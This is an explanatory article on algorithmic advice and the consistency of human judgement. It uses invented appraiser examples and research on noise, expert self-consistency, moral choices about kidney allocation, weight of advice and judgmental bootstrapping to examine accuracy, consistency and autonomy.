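# Algorithmic advice, the consistency of human judgement, and autonomy

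## What are algorithmic advice, consistency and autonomy?

Algorithmic advice is a suggestion, score or answer that a computer system produces and shows to a person, who then makes the decision. Examples include a hospital system's warning that a patient may be developing sepsis and a chatbot's answer to someone asking whether to take a job. Algorithmic advice is one form of decision support, which includes any system meant to help a person decide, even one that only sets out the relevant facts and recommends nothing. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study whether such systems make people's decisions more accurate and more consistent, and whether those decisions remain their own.

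Suppose Ruth estimates apartment prices. She reads a short description: one bedroom, 702 square feet, $443 a month in maintenance fees, about an eighth of a mile to the subway. She estimates $600,000. A computer then shows her its estimate, $900,000, and she may revise hers. She settles on $750,000. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) gave 643 people much the same task with New York apartments. The apartment description comes from their study, but Ruth and the price estimates are invented.

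### The judge-and-advisor experiment

Ruth has just done the standard experiment on advice, which researchers call the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is whoever makes the decision. The judge gives a first answer, sees the answer of an advisor (a person or an algorithm), and then gives a final answer. Sniezek and Buckley set out the design in 1995, and Harvey and Fischer added its usual measure in 1997, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology.

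The design depends on the first answer. If Ruth had seen the computer's $900,000 before giving an answer of her own, nobody could tell whether she had moved a long way towards the computer's figure to reach $750,000 or would have named $750,000 anyway.

The measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

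For Ruth, the weight is (750,000 − 600,000) ÷ (900,000 − 600,000) = 0.5, so she moved halfway from her first estimate to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it completely.

The formula gives undefined or misleading weights in some cases. If the computer's figure equals Ruth's, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two figures are close, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, if she starts at $600,000, receives advice of $610,000 and settles on $620,000, the weight is 2. If she reacts against advice of $900,000 by dropping from $600,000 to $450,000, the weight is −0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, set every weight below 0 to 0 and every weight above 1 to 1. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, used absolute differences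 instead, so Ruth's drop to $450,000 would give a weight of +0.5, the same as if she had moved equally far towards the computer's figure. Average weights from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to grant a defendant bail. If the two options are coded as 0 and 1, the weight a person gives to advice can only be 0 or 1, and the average over many people is the share who switched. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used a version of the experiment adapted to such decisions. Participants saw the model's advice only when it contradicted their first choice, because in a trial run with ten students nobody had changed their mind after advice that matched it.

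Logg and colleagues explain that when the advisor is one other person picked at random, the judge generally does best to average the two answers, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, because two people's errors partly cancel. In practice, people move only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards the advice, which makes them less accurate. The best weight is above 0.5 if the advisor is better than the judge and below 0.5 if the advisor is worse. In 2022, Pálfi and colleagues found an average weight of about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system's help. That figure alone therefore cannot show whether the doctors relied on the advice too much or too little.

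Ruth's case illustrates the same point. She moved halfway to the computer's estimate, so the weight is 0.5 whatever the apartment sells for. That move cuts her error from $100,000 to $50,000 if the apartment sells for $700,000, but raises it from $100,000 to $250,000 if it sells for $500,000.

### Bias and noise

Ruth now has a colleague, Omar, and they both value an apartment worth $800,000. Ruth estimates $740,000 and Omar $660,000. Their estimates are wrong in two ways. They average $700,000, which is $100,000 too low, and they differ from each other, each falling $40,000 from that average.

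In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony distinguish bias from noise. Bias is the average error, and noise is unwanted variability in judgements of the same case. Sibony insists on the word "unwanted" because people often have no reason to want everyone to judge alike. Disagreement between film critics is therefore not noise, but disagreement between two doctors about one patient's diagnosis is, because they cannot both be right.

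The mean squared error of a set of judgements splits into a part from bias and a part from noise, according to *Noise*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books of the book that Kahneman and Sibony wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. These parts are the square of the bias and the square of the noise. In thousands of dollars, Ruth's error is 60 and Omar's is 140, so their mean squared error is 11,600, which is 100² for the bias plus 40² for the noise.

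We need to know the true price to measure bias but not noise. Ruth and Omar differ by $80,000 whatever the apartment is worth, so an organisation can measure its noise by giving the same case to many employees who work separately. Kahneman and Sibony call this a noise audit. Sibony says that at one investment firm that tried it, two analysts valuing the same company differed by 44 percent on average, and the firm's leaders had been unaware of this.

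Noise has three sources, and a remedy for one does little to reduce another. Suppose Ruth and Omar each price two apartments on Monday, then price both again on Thursday without recognising them.

| Appraiser | Apartment | Monday | Thursday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | small, beside the subway | $820,000 | $780,000 | $800,000 |
| Ruth | large, far from the subway | $690,000 | $710,000 | $700,000 |
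| Omar | small, beside the subway | $640,000 | $660,000 | $650,000 |
| Omar | large, far from the subway | $760,000 | $740,000 | $750,000 |

Across everything they price, Ruth averages $750,000 and Omar averages $700,000. This difference between people's average levels is level noise. The two also rank the apartments in opposite orders, because on both days Ruth gives more weight to the subway and Omar to floor space. Lasting differences in how people treat particular kinds of case are stable pattern noise. The appraisers' prices for the same apartments also changed between Monday and Thursday. This is occasion noise, in which one person judges the same case differently at different times because of mood, weather or whatever came before. Kahneman's example is that judges give harsher sentences on hot days.

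Here too, the squares add up. In thousands of dollars, each appraiser's general level is 25 from the joint average of 725, which contributes 25², or 625. Their opposite tastes move each apartment's figure by a further 50, which contributes 2,500. The swings between the two days contribute 175 on average. Occasion noise therefore makes up about a twentieth of the total of 3,300. If Ruth and Omar each repeated on Thursday exactly what they had said on Monday, nearly all the noise in this invented office would remain. To remove the rest, one of them would have to judge more like the other, or both would have to judge more like some third standard.

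Real proportions vary by type of work. According to Sibony, only about a quarter of a performance review rating reflects the employee's performance, and the rest is noise of all three kinds combined.

### Consistency, accuracy and autonomy

The everyday phrase "good judgement" covers three properties that need separate names. Self-consistency means that a person judges a case the same way they judged it, or a relevantly similar one, before. Agreement between people means that different people judge the same case alike. Accuracy means that a judgement is close to the truth, where there is one. Computer scientists often call self-consistency "intra-annotator consistency" and agreement between people "inter-annotator consistency".

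Each can occur without the others. Suppose an apartment is worth $800,000, and Ruth and Omar price it in March and again in September.

Ruth says $600,000 both times and Omar says $1,000,000 both times. Both are perfectly self-consistent, they disagree by $400,000, and both are badly wrong.

Or suppose they both rely on the same software, and an update changes it over the summer. In March both say $600,000, and in September both say $1,000,000. They agree with each other both times, but each contradicts their own earlier figure, and neither is ever close to the correct one.

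Accuracy without self-consistency or agreement is harder to construct. Say Ruth gives $760,000 and then $840,000, and Omar the reverse. A lender who needs a figure within $50,000 of the true value would accept all four estimates, yet each appraiser has shifted by $80,000, and they differ from each other by $80,000 on both dates. Estimates that are all within $50,000 of the true value can differ by at most $100,000, so accuracy limits inconsistency, but appraisers who are self-consistent or agree with each other can still be wrong by any amount.

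Data from real courts show why it is useful to measure consistency between judges separately from each judge's own consistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions, compared decisions in similar cases because no two judges in its data had decided the same case. When different judges decided similar cases, their outcomes matched about half the time, and at most about 60 percent of the time. When the same judge decided similar cases, the outcomes matched at least about 60 percent of the time. A defendant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case, even though each judge followed something like a rule of their own. Some of the mismatches may reflect differences between the cases that the comparison missed.

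A person who copied an excellent computer every time could score perfectly on all three properties without exercising any judgement. Autonomy means governing one's own decisions, and *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes it as requiring both competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to make informed judgements in a domain and to notice when they go wrong. Authenticity is deciding by values that are one's own and not the product of distorting influence. If Ruth can no longer tell when the computer's estimate is absurd, her competence has suffered, even if her figures usually look good.

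### From aversion to overreliance

For decades, researchers worried that people would not listen to algorithms. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasting, including forecasts of academic performance and parole violations. He concluded that simple statistical formulas beat human experts, but the experts did not believe him. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that the formulas were 10 percent more accurate on average. Researchers then tried to explain why people still preferred the experts' forecasts.

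The field took the term "algorithm aversion" from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used it to mean a loss of confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the main task, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Beforehand, some saw a statistical model make 15 predictions and how each turned out, some saw only their own results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. The model's predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, against 0.16 for the humans. Seeing a person make mistakes did not comparably reduce willingness to choose a person. Later writers often cited the paper as evidence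 of a general distrust of algorithms, although participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human.

Logg and colleagues tested the broader claim in 2019 and found the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed all of them the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound off his actual weight. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. The gap reappeared when people forecast the ranking of pop songs and predicted who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment, they expected aversion on average.

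The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between a model and a human forecaster, often themselves, after watching the model make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues changed only the label on a piece of advice whose errors nobody had seen. In 2023, Leffrang and colleagues combined elements of both designs by giving a small sample of 87 people one very bad forecast of a river's level followed by nine good ones. They did not find that people turned away from the algorithm in particular after the bad forecast, and reliance on it grew over the later rounds. All of this work is now historical, since the advice came from regression formulas, averages of other people's guesses and short numerical forecasts, none of which could respond to objections.

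The present worry is the opposite, overreliance, which means following advice when it is wrong and the person could have done better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats automation bias, the habit of relying on a system's output and discounting evidence against it, as a risk to human autonomy. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds the concern that people who rely on such systems for long enough lose the skill to catch the systems' mistakes.

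Part of this reversal probably comes from how the experiments were designed. Studies that give nearly perfect advice can reveal people who listen too little, as Logg's participants did at 0.45, while studies that plant errors in the advice can reveal people who listen too much. Both kinds measure how far people follow the computer, and many also measure whether people's answers improve. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues noted in 2024 that little earlier work had examined how algorithmic assistance affects consistency.

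## How often do people contradict their own earlier decisions?

Researchers can give one person the same case twice, far enough apart that the person is unlikely to recognise it. This measures self-consistency more cleanly than the study of bail decisions did.

### Experts who see the same case twice

In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (2022), Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which clinicians judged the same medical images twice. In the first, 102 radiologists each read 109 mammograms and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. Three to nine months later they read another 110, without knowing that 46 to 58 of these were repeats. The median radiologist reversed 21 percent of the repeated decisions, and the middle half of the group reversed between 14 and 28 percent. In the second experiment,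 13 radiologists and chiropractors checked 300 X-rays of the lower spine for serious abnormalities, then checked the same 300 three months later and reversed 13 percent of their decisions.

The radiologists' reversal rate of 21 percent is about half what chance would produce. On the first reading, the median radiologist was right about 72 percent of the repeated mammograms. Someone with an independent 72 percent chance of being right on each reading would reverse 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or 40 percent, of their decisions. However, every repeated mammogram came from a woman without cancer, so the 21 percent figure measures how often radiologists change their minds about recalling a healthy woman. They may do so more or less often when there is a tumour.

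The Harvard Business Review article *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) reported two figures that often appear in discussions of noise. When software developers estimated the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average. Pathologists' two ratings of the same biopsies correlated at 0.61.

For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced developers to estimate how many hours 60 programming tasks would take, in three sessions about a month apart. Six tasks appeared twice, which gave 42 pairs of estimates. For each pair, Grimstad and Jørgensen divided the larger estimate by the smaller and subtracted one, so 10 hours and 15 hours are 50 percent apart. The mean difference was 71 percent and the median was 50 percent, because a few very large differences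 raised the mean. One developer estimated 80 hours for a task the first time and 30 hours the second.

The percentage also depends on the formula. In a blog post on the Harvard Business Review article, Jason Collins explains that its noise audits divided the gap between two people's figures by the average of the two. Measured this way, employees of two financial companies differed from their colleagues by 48 and 60 percent on average. The same formula gives about 44 percent for the developers' 42 pairs, so comparing the 71 percent with the audits' results could wrongly suggest that people disagree with themselves more than with their colleagues.

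The most self-consistent developer, with a median inconsistency of 11 percent, had a median error of 81 percent in an earlier experiment. The overall correlation between consistency and accuracy changed sign when this developer was excluded. Grimstad and Jørgensen studied only seven people, so they could not establish whether consistent estimators are usually more accurate.

The pathologists' figure is harder to interpret. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, which could happen even if a pathologist rated every biopsy one grade more severe the second time. So we cannot tell from a correlation of 0.61 how many diagnoses changed. Collins read the figure in the original paper as 0.63, a difference too small to matter.

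None of these numbers is a general rate of human inconsistency. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases more than once, found that consistency differed between fields, and called what is known about the subject "quite meager". Grimstad and Jørgensen cite earlier work in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers.

### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

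In the mammogram and spine data, the rate of reversals varied more between cases than between experts. Litvinova and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an expert notices a few cues in an image, such as the edge of a mass or its density, and goes with the majority of them. On a second viewing, the expert notices a new set of cues, which may point the other way.

Suppose a radiologist notices three cues each time she reads an image and follows the majority. If 90 percent of the cues in an image point to the correct diagnosis, she is right 97 percent of the time, and two of her readings of it conflict about 5 percent of the time. If only 60 percent do, she is right 65 percent of the time and two readings conflict 46 percent of the time. If the image is misleading and only 10 percent do, she is wrong 97 percent of the time, but two readings still conflict only about 5 percent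 of the time. In this model, consistency depends on how clearly the cues point in one direction, whether or not that direction is correct.

If experts draw on the same cues, each expert should waver most on the images that experts disagree about. Litvinova and colleagues found this pattern in both datasets. The more the experts initially disagreed about an image, the less confident each of them was and the more likely each was to reverse their own diagnosis months later, although none of them knew the others' diagnoses. In the mammogram data, this held even for images that most radiologists got wrong. The spine data contained too few such images for a firm answer.

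When an expert gave two conflicting diagnoses of the same case, choosing the more confident one gave better results than picking at random in both datasets. This works only where experts are usually right, because experts are more confident, as well as more consistent, when a case is clearer.

### Choosing who should get a kidney

Follow-up tests can show which of a radiologist's two answers was correct, but there is usually no such check for moral decisions. To measure how stable people's answers are in one such decision, two connected research teams asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney.

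Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for the first and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came back in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make them harder to recognise. One of the repeated pairs was this:

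| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Expected weekly work hours | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

The researchers measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match that person's most frequent answer. If Ruth sees this pair ten times and chooses Patient A eight times, her response stability is 80 percent. With two options, the score cannot fall below 50 percent. Even someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 62 percent over ten rounds, because whichever patient won more tosses would count as the usual choice.

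In the second study, people gave their usual answer to each of the three pairs designed to be easy at least 99 percent of the time on average. For the three controversial pairs, the averages ranged from 86 to 88 percent. Only one pair in the first study really divided the participants, and its average was 90 percent. People therefore departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs 10 to 14 percent of the time, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six repeated pairs.

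These percentages measure how often people departed from their usual answer, so they can't be compared directly with the radiologists' higher figure of 21 percent, which measures how often two readings conflicted. Ruth departed from her usual answer 20 percent of the time. But 16 of the 45 possible pairs of her ten answers contain one vote for each patient, so two answers picked at random would conflict 36 percent of the time. A similar calculation from the averages and spread in the second study suggests that two of a participant's answers to a controversial pair would conflict roughly a fifth of the time, about as often as the radiologists' two readings did.

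*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with more participants and described each patient by eight features. It analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

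Even on the easiest pairs in this study, people's decisions were less stable than on the easy pairs in the earlier studies. This may be partly because the easiest pairs still involved a serious trade-off. In one, the patient who was worse on seven features would gain five more years of life from the transplant.

### Whether people change their rule

Response stability covers only the few cases that people see repeatedly. To test whether people also kept the same general way of weighing one patient against another, both teams fitted one statistical model to each person's 60 answers from one session and another to their answers from the next, then compared the two models' predictions for many patient pairs.

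In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, models fitted to the same person's answers from two sessions agreed on about 80 percent of pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly. To measure how much, the researchers generated artificial answers from a fixed rule that favoured whoever had waited longer, settled ties by the number of dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed on only 88 to 89 percent of pairs. If real people's rules are about as easy to recover, more than half of the apparent change between sessions came from errors in fitting the models.

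Models of different people agreed on 73 to 75 percent of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues found it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with other people. The true gap is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, and so had less fitting error than the models used to compare a person with themselves.

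Keswani and colleagues added a correction for chance, since two unrelated models will often pick the same patient by luck. Their measure, model stability, is:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the model of Ruth's Monday answers and the model of her Thursday answers pick the same patient in 8,000 of 10,000 random pairs, an observed agreement of 0.80. If each model picks the patient on the left half the time, two unrelated models would agree on half the pairs, or 0.50. Ruth's model stability is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

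Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). People with low response stability also tended to have low model stability (correlation 0.65). Part of that link is expected, because occasional random answers will alter the fitted model even if the person's priorities don't change. Low model stability is therefore weak evidence that someone has adopted new principles.

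Instability also makes a person's decisions harder to predict from their past ones. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures of instability and trained models on part of each person's answers. The best-known type of model they tried had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the unstable half on both measures than for people in the stable half on both.

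### What predicts a changed answer

The best predictor of whether people contradict themselves in both kidney studies is how close the decision is for the person making it. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up a score for each patient. Suppose that, judging by her other answers, Ruth gives one point for each year of life gained and two for each year of waiting. A patient with 25 years to gain and 5 years of waiting scores 35, and one with 20 and 7 scores 34, so her choice could easily go either way. If the second patient had waited only one year, the scores would be 35 and 22, and she would probably choose the first patient every time. For the controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the gap between the scores correlated at 0.43 with the stability of participants' answers.

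This link between difficulty and inconsistency could be an artefact, because the researchers inferred difficulty from the participants' own choices. Keswani and colleagues reduced this risk by estimating the feature weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and they still found that people were less consistent on close calls. They also set the number of trade-offs in each pair in advance, so its effect can be measured without estimated weights. Participants were most consistent on pairs that differed on all eight features, seven of which favoured the same patient. They were less consistent on pairs that differed on only four features, with two favouring each patient. Conflict between features therefore seems to affect consistency more than the number of features that differ.

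Haste does not explain most of the changes. On the controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took longer on average when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair. Keswani and colleagues likewise found that people who took longer gave slightly less stable answers. They also found that answers were less stable among people who spread their attention over many features than among those who relied on one or two.

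### A changed mind or a lapse

The participants in the kidney studies were not doctors or patients, and their answers did not affect who received a kidney. Real stakes might make people more careful or make close decisions harder. Of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. If the most conscientious people stayed, the results understate how much the public wavers. Recognition could have the same effect, since someone who remembers a pair from two days earlier can repeat their answer.

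Response stability also does not reflect the order of the answers. Suppose Ruth chooses Patient A in the first five rounds and Patient B in the last five, while Omar alternates between them. Both have a response stability of 50 percent, but Ruth seems to have changed her mind, while Omar seems unable to decide. Omar may also consider the two patients equally deserving, in which case he has not contradicted himself. Participants in the studies had no way to declare a tie.

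In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back to change the choice less than 2 percent of the time. Most answers that contradicted earlier ones were therefore probably what people meant to choose at that moment, not simple slips. This doesn't settle whether a given change was an error or a legitimate revision.

Keswani and colleagues found that participants with stable responses relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what they cared about, or grown tired and stopped reading the other features. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

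## Why should decision support aim at consistency with a person's own past decisions?

Decision support could try to bring Ruth's valuations closer to the true price, to Omar's valuations, or to her own earlier ones. The last aim needs the most defence, because a person can be consistently wrong. Its defenders can argue that it reduces error, that similar cases deserve similar treatment, that it can be pursued even when nobody knows the correct answer, and that it respects the person's own standards. Researchers have tested the argument about error most thoroughly. It holds for estimates, within limits, but it is an even stronger argument for some of the alternatives.

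### Less error

Suppose an office's valuations have a bias of 10 and noise of 20, in thousands of dollars. Their mean squared error is 10² + 20², or 500. If occasion noise is 12, it contributes 12², or 144, of the 400 due to noise, and lasting differences between the appraisers contribute the other 256. If every appraiser always gave their settled view of an apartment, the 144 would disappear and the mean squared error would fall by 29 percent, to 356. The square root of the mean squared error, which is in thousands of dollars, would fall by only 16 percent, from about 22.4 to 18.9.

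The gain depends on how the appraisers become consistent. If a system looks up Ruth's last figure for an apartment and she repeats it, she is perfectly self-consistent but no more accurate. That figure reflects her mood on the day she gave it, so repeating it keeps the error, and the expected total stays at 500. If the system instead averages four of her earlier judgements, her swings partly cancel and their contribution to the total drops to 144 ÷ 4, or 36.

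| Answer used | Bias | Lasting differences | Occasion noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new judgement | 100 | 256 | 144 | 500 |
| One earlier judgement, repeated | 100 | 256 | 144 | 500 |
| Average of four earlier judgements by one person | 100 | 256 | 36 | 392 |
| The person's settled view | 100 | 256 | 0 | 356 |
| Average of one judgement each from four people | 100 | 64 | 36 | 200 |

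The table assumes that the swings are independent. If Ruth remembers her first figure when she gives the next three, averaging her figures removes less of the swing. The last row also assumes that the four appraisers' tastes are unrelated. If they are, asking three colleagues reduces error far more than perfect self-consistency would.

For yes-or-no decisions, self-consistency can lower accuracy. Suppose a doctor reads 100 images. She has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 70 clear images and a 30 percent chance on each of 30 misleading ones, so on average she gets 72 right (63 + 9). If she always gave her usual answer, she would get all the clear images right and all the misleading ones wrong, for a total of 70. With 80 clear images and 20 misleading ones, consistency would help slightly, raising the total from 78 to 80. Unlike an appraiser, who can average her earlier figures,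 the doctor must choose the answer she has given most often, which is wrong for the misleading images.

### The model of the judge

Ruth will rarely price the same apartment four times. A model of the judge instead uses one judgement on each of many different apartments. An analyst records Ruth's prices and the facts she saw, which researchers call cues, then uses regression to find the formula that best reproduces her prices. The formula might be $300,000, plus $500 per square foot, minus $200,000 per mile to the subway. For a 702-square-foot apartment an eighth of a mile from the subway, it always gives $626,000. Ruth's good and bad days push individual prices up and down, but these effects mostly cancel out in the formula, leaving her usual weighting of the cues. The analyst doesn't need the apartments' sale prices.

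Researchers call this technique judgmental bootstrapping, because forecasters seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. It is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes an early example. In 1963, Bowman fitted formulas to managers' decisions about production and staffing at companies that made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. At three of the four companies, following the formula would have improved on the managers' actual decisions.

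The classic test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). It used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 questionnaire scores per patient. The clinicians' ratings correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the models of the clinicians at 0.31. The model was more accurate than its own clinician in 86 percent of cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, the models were still more accurate 72 percent of the time.

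The improvement was real but small, and two alternatives did better. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a simple formula that earlier research had derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44. A model of the average clinician was no more accurate than the average itself, probably because averaging the ratings had already removed most of the noise.

### When the person beats the model

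Goldberg used an equation from the "lens model", a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, to work out when a model will beat its judge. It compares two formulas built on the same cues, one that best predicts the true outcome and one that best predicts the person's judgement:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Meaning | Ruth's value |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ, achievement | correlation between the person's judgements and the true outcomes | to be found |
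| G, matching | correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.95 |
| Rₑ, predictability of the outcome | correlation between the true outcomes and the first formula's predictions | 0.7 |
| Rₛ, predictability of the judge | correlation between the person's judgements and the second formula's predictions | 0.8 |
| C, residual correlation | correlation between what the first formula misses in the outcomes and what the second misses in the judgements | 0 |

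The first part of the equation measures how much accuracy Ruth gets from weighing the cues, and the second measures what she knows beyond the formula. With a residual correlation of 0, she knows nothing more, and her achievement is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.53. Her model follows its formula exactly, so its Rₛ is 1, the second part is 0, and its achievement is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.67.

Suppose Ruth also notices things that the formula leaves out, such as the smell of damp. Then C is above 0, and she gains C × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.43 × C. Her model is ahead of her by 0.13, so she does better than it only if C is above about 0.31.

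The clinicians in Goldberg's study had an average residual correlation of 0.08. This was below the break-even point of about 0.13 that the equation gives for their average values (0.68 for matching, 0.46 for the predictability of the diagnosis and 0.77 for the predictability of the clinician). The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the clinicians clearly beat their models at only one of these, by 0.20 to 0.13. Their residual correlation there was 0.19.

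Later reviews found the same pattern across many fields. Armstrong collected eleven comparisons from psychology, education, personnel, marketing and finance. The model was more accurate than the person in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) gathered lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks (249 in the version published in 2008) and almost 320,000 judgements. The average achievement was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of them.

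Karelaia and Hogarth estimated the 0.64 from the equation and did not test the models on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticises earlier reviews for not properly correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies. The theoretical case is more modest than the averages suggest. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that the technique improves judgement "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions".

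Karelaia and Hogarth call Rₛ "response consistency", but a consistent person can have a low value. Suppose Ruth always takes $50,000 off an apartment that is both on the ground floor and next to a bar. Under a formula that contains only size and distance to the subway, these deductions will look like random swings. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average residual correlation was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts more often know something the formula omits. The models' advantage was also smaller for experts, and for people who had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving them from an experimenter.

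Repeated cases can distinguish between the two explanations. If Ruth sees the same apartment several times without remembering it and departs from her formula in the same way each time, the departure is part of her rule. If the departure varies, it is occasion noise. A system that treats everything its formula cannot explain as noise will remove some of the person's knowledge along with their lapses.

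### Whether the person's own weights matter

The success of these models seems to suggest that people have good rules and apply them badly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing models of people with formulas that no person had followed. For each of five tasks, he and Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth.

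| Task | Person | Model of the person | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students admitted at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
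| Worth of coloured ellipses, under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random formulas did about as well as the models of people overall, and equal weights beat the models on every task, because formulas with quite different weights often give similar answers. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that gives the first twice the weight of the second still correlates at 0.80 with one that does the reverse. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from choosing relevant cues, knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and adding them up the same way every time.

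The Oregon ratings come from Dawes's 1971 study of admissions to a psychology doctorate. Later writers often cite this study in support of modelling the judge. Armstrong reports that the model's predictions correlated with students' success about twice as strongly as the committee's did. Dawes's table shows a smaller gain, from 0.19 for the committee to 0.25 for the model, and he notes that the committee's figure is based on only 23 students.

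These results weaken the argument from error. They are a reason to apply some sensible rule consistently, but not to prefer Ruth's rule to equal weights or to the average of her whole office. Someone who wants Ruth to be consistent with herself in particular needs another argument.

### Like treatment of like cases

Suppose two neighbours own identical apartments, and the city taxes them on Ruth's valuations. She values one at $820,000 on Monday and the other at $780,000 on Thursday, so the first owner pays more tax for an identical apartment. That owner has a legitimate complaint whatever the apartments are worth, so this argument for self-consistency does not depend on how accurate her valuations are.

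Ruth's decisions differed from a fair lottery, even if both owners had the same chance of meeting her on a generous day. Fair lotteries are usually public, and people use them when they have no better way to choose. Ruth had the relevant facts on both days, and neither owner knew that luck was involved.

A more serious limit is that self-consistency equalises treatment only among people who come before the same judge. Even if every judge in the bail study became perfectly self-consistent, defendants' chances would still depend on which judge heard the case, perhaps even more so. In the invented office, 256 of the 400 units of noise come from lasting differences between appraisers. Self-consistency would not remove those differences, so an owner whose neighbour got Omar as an appraiser would still have grounds for complaint.

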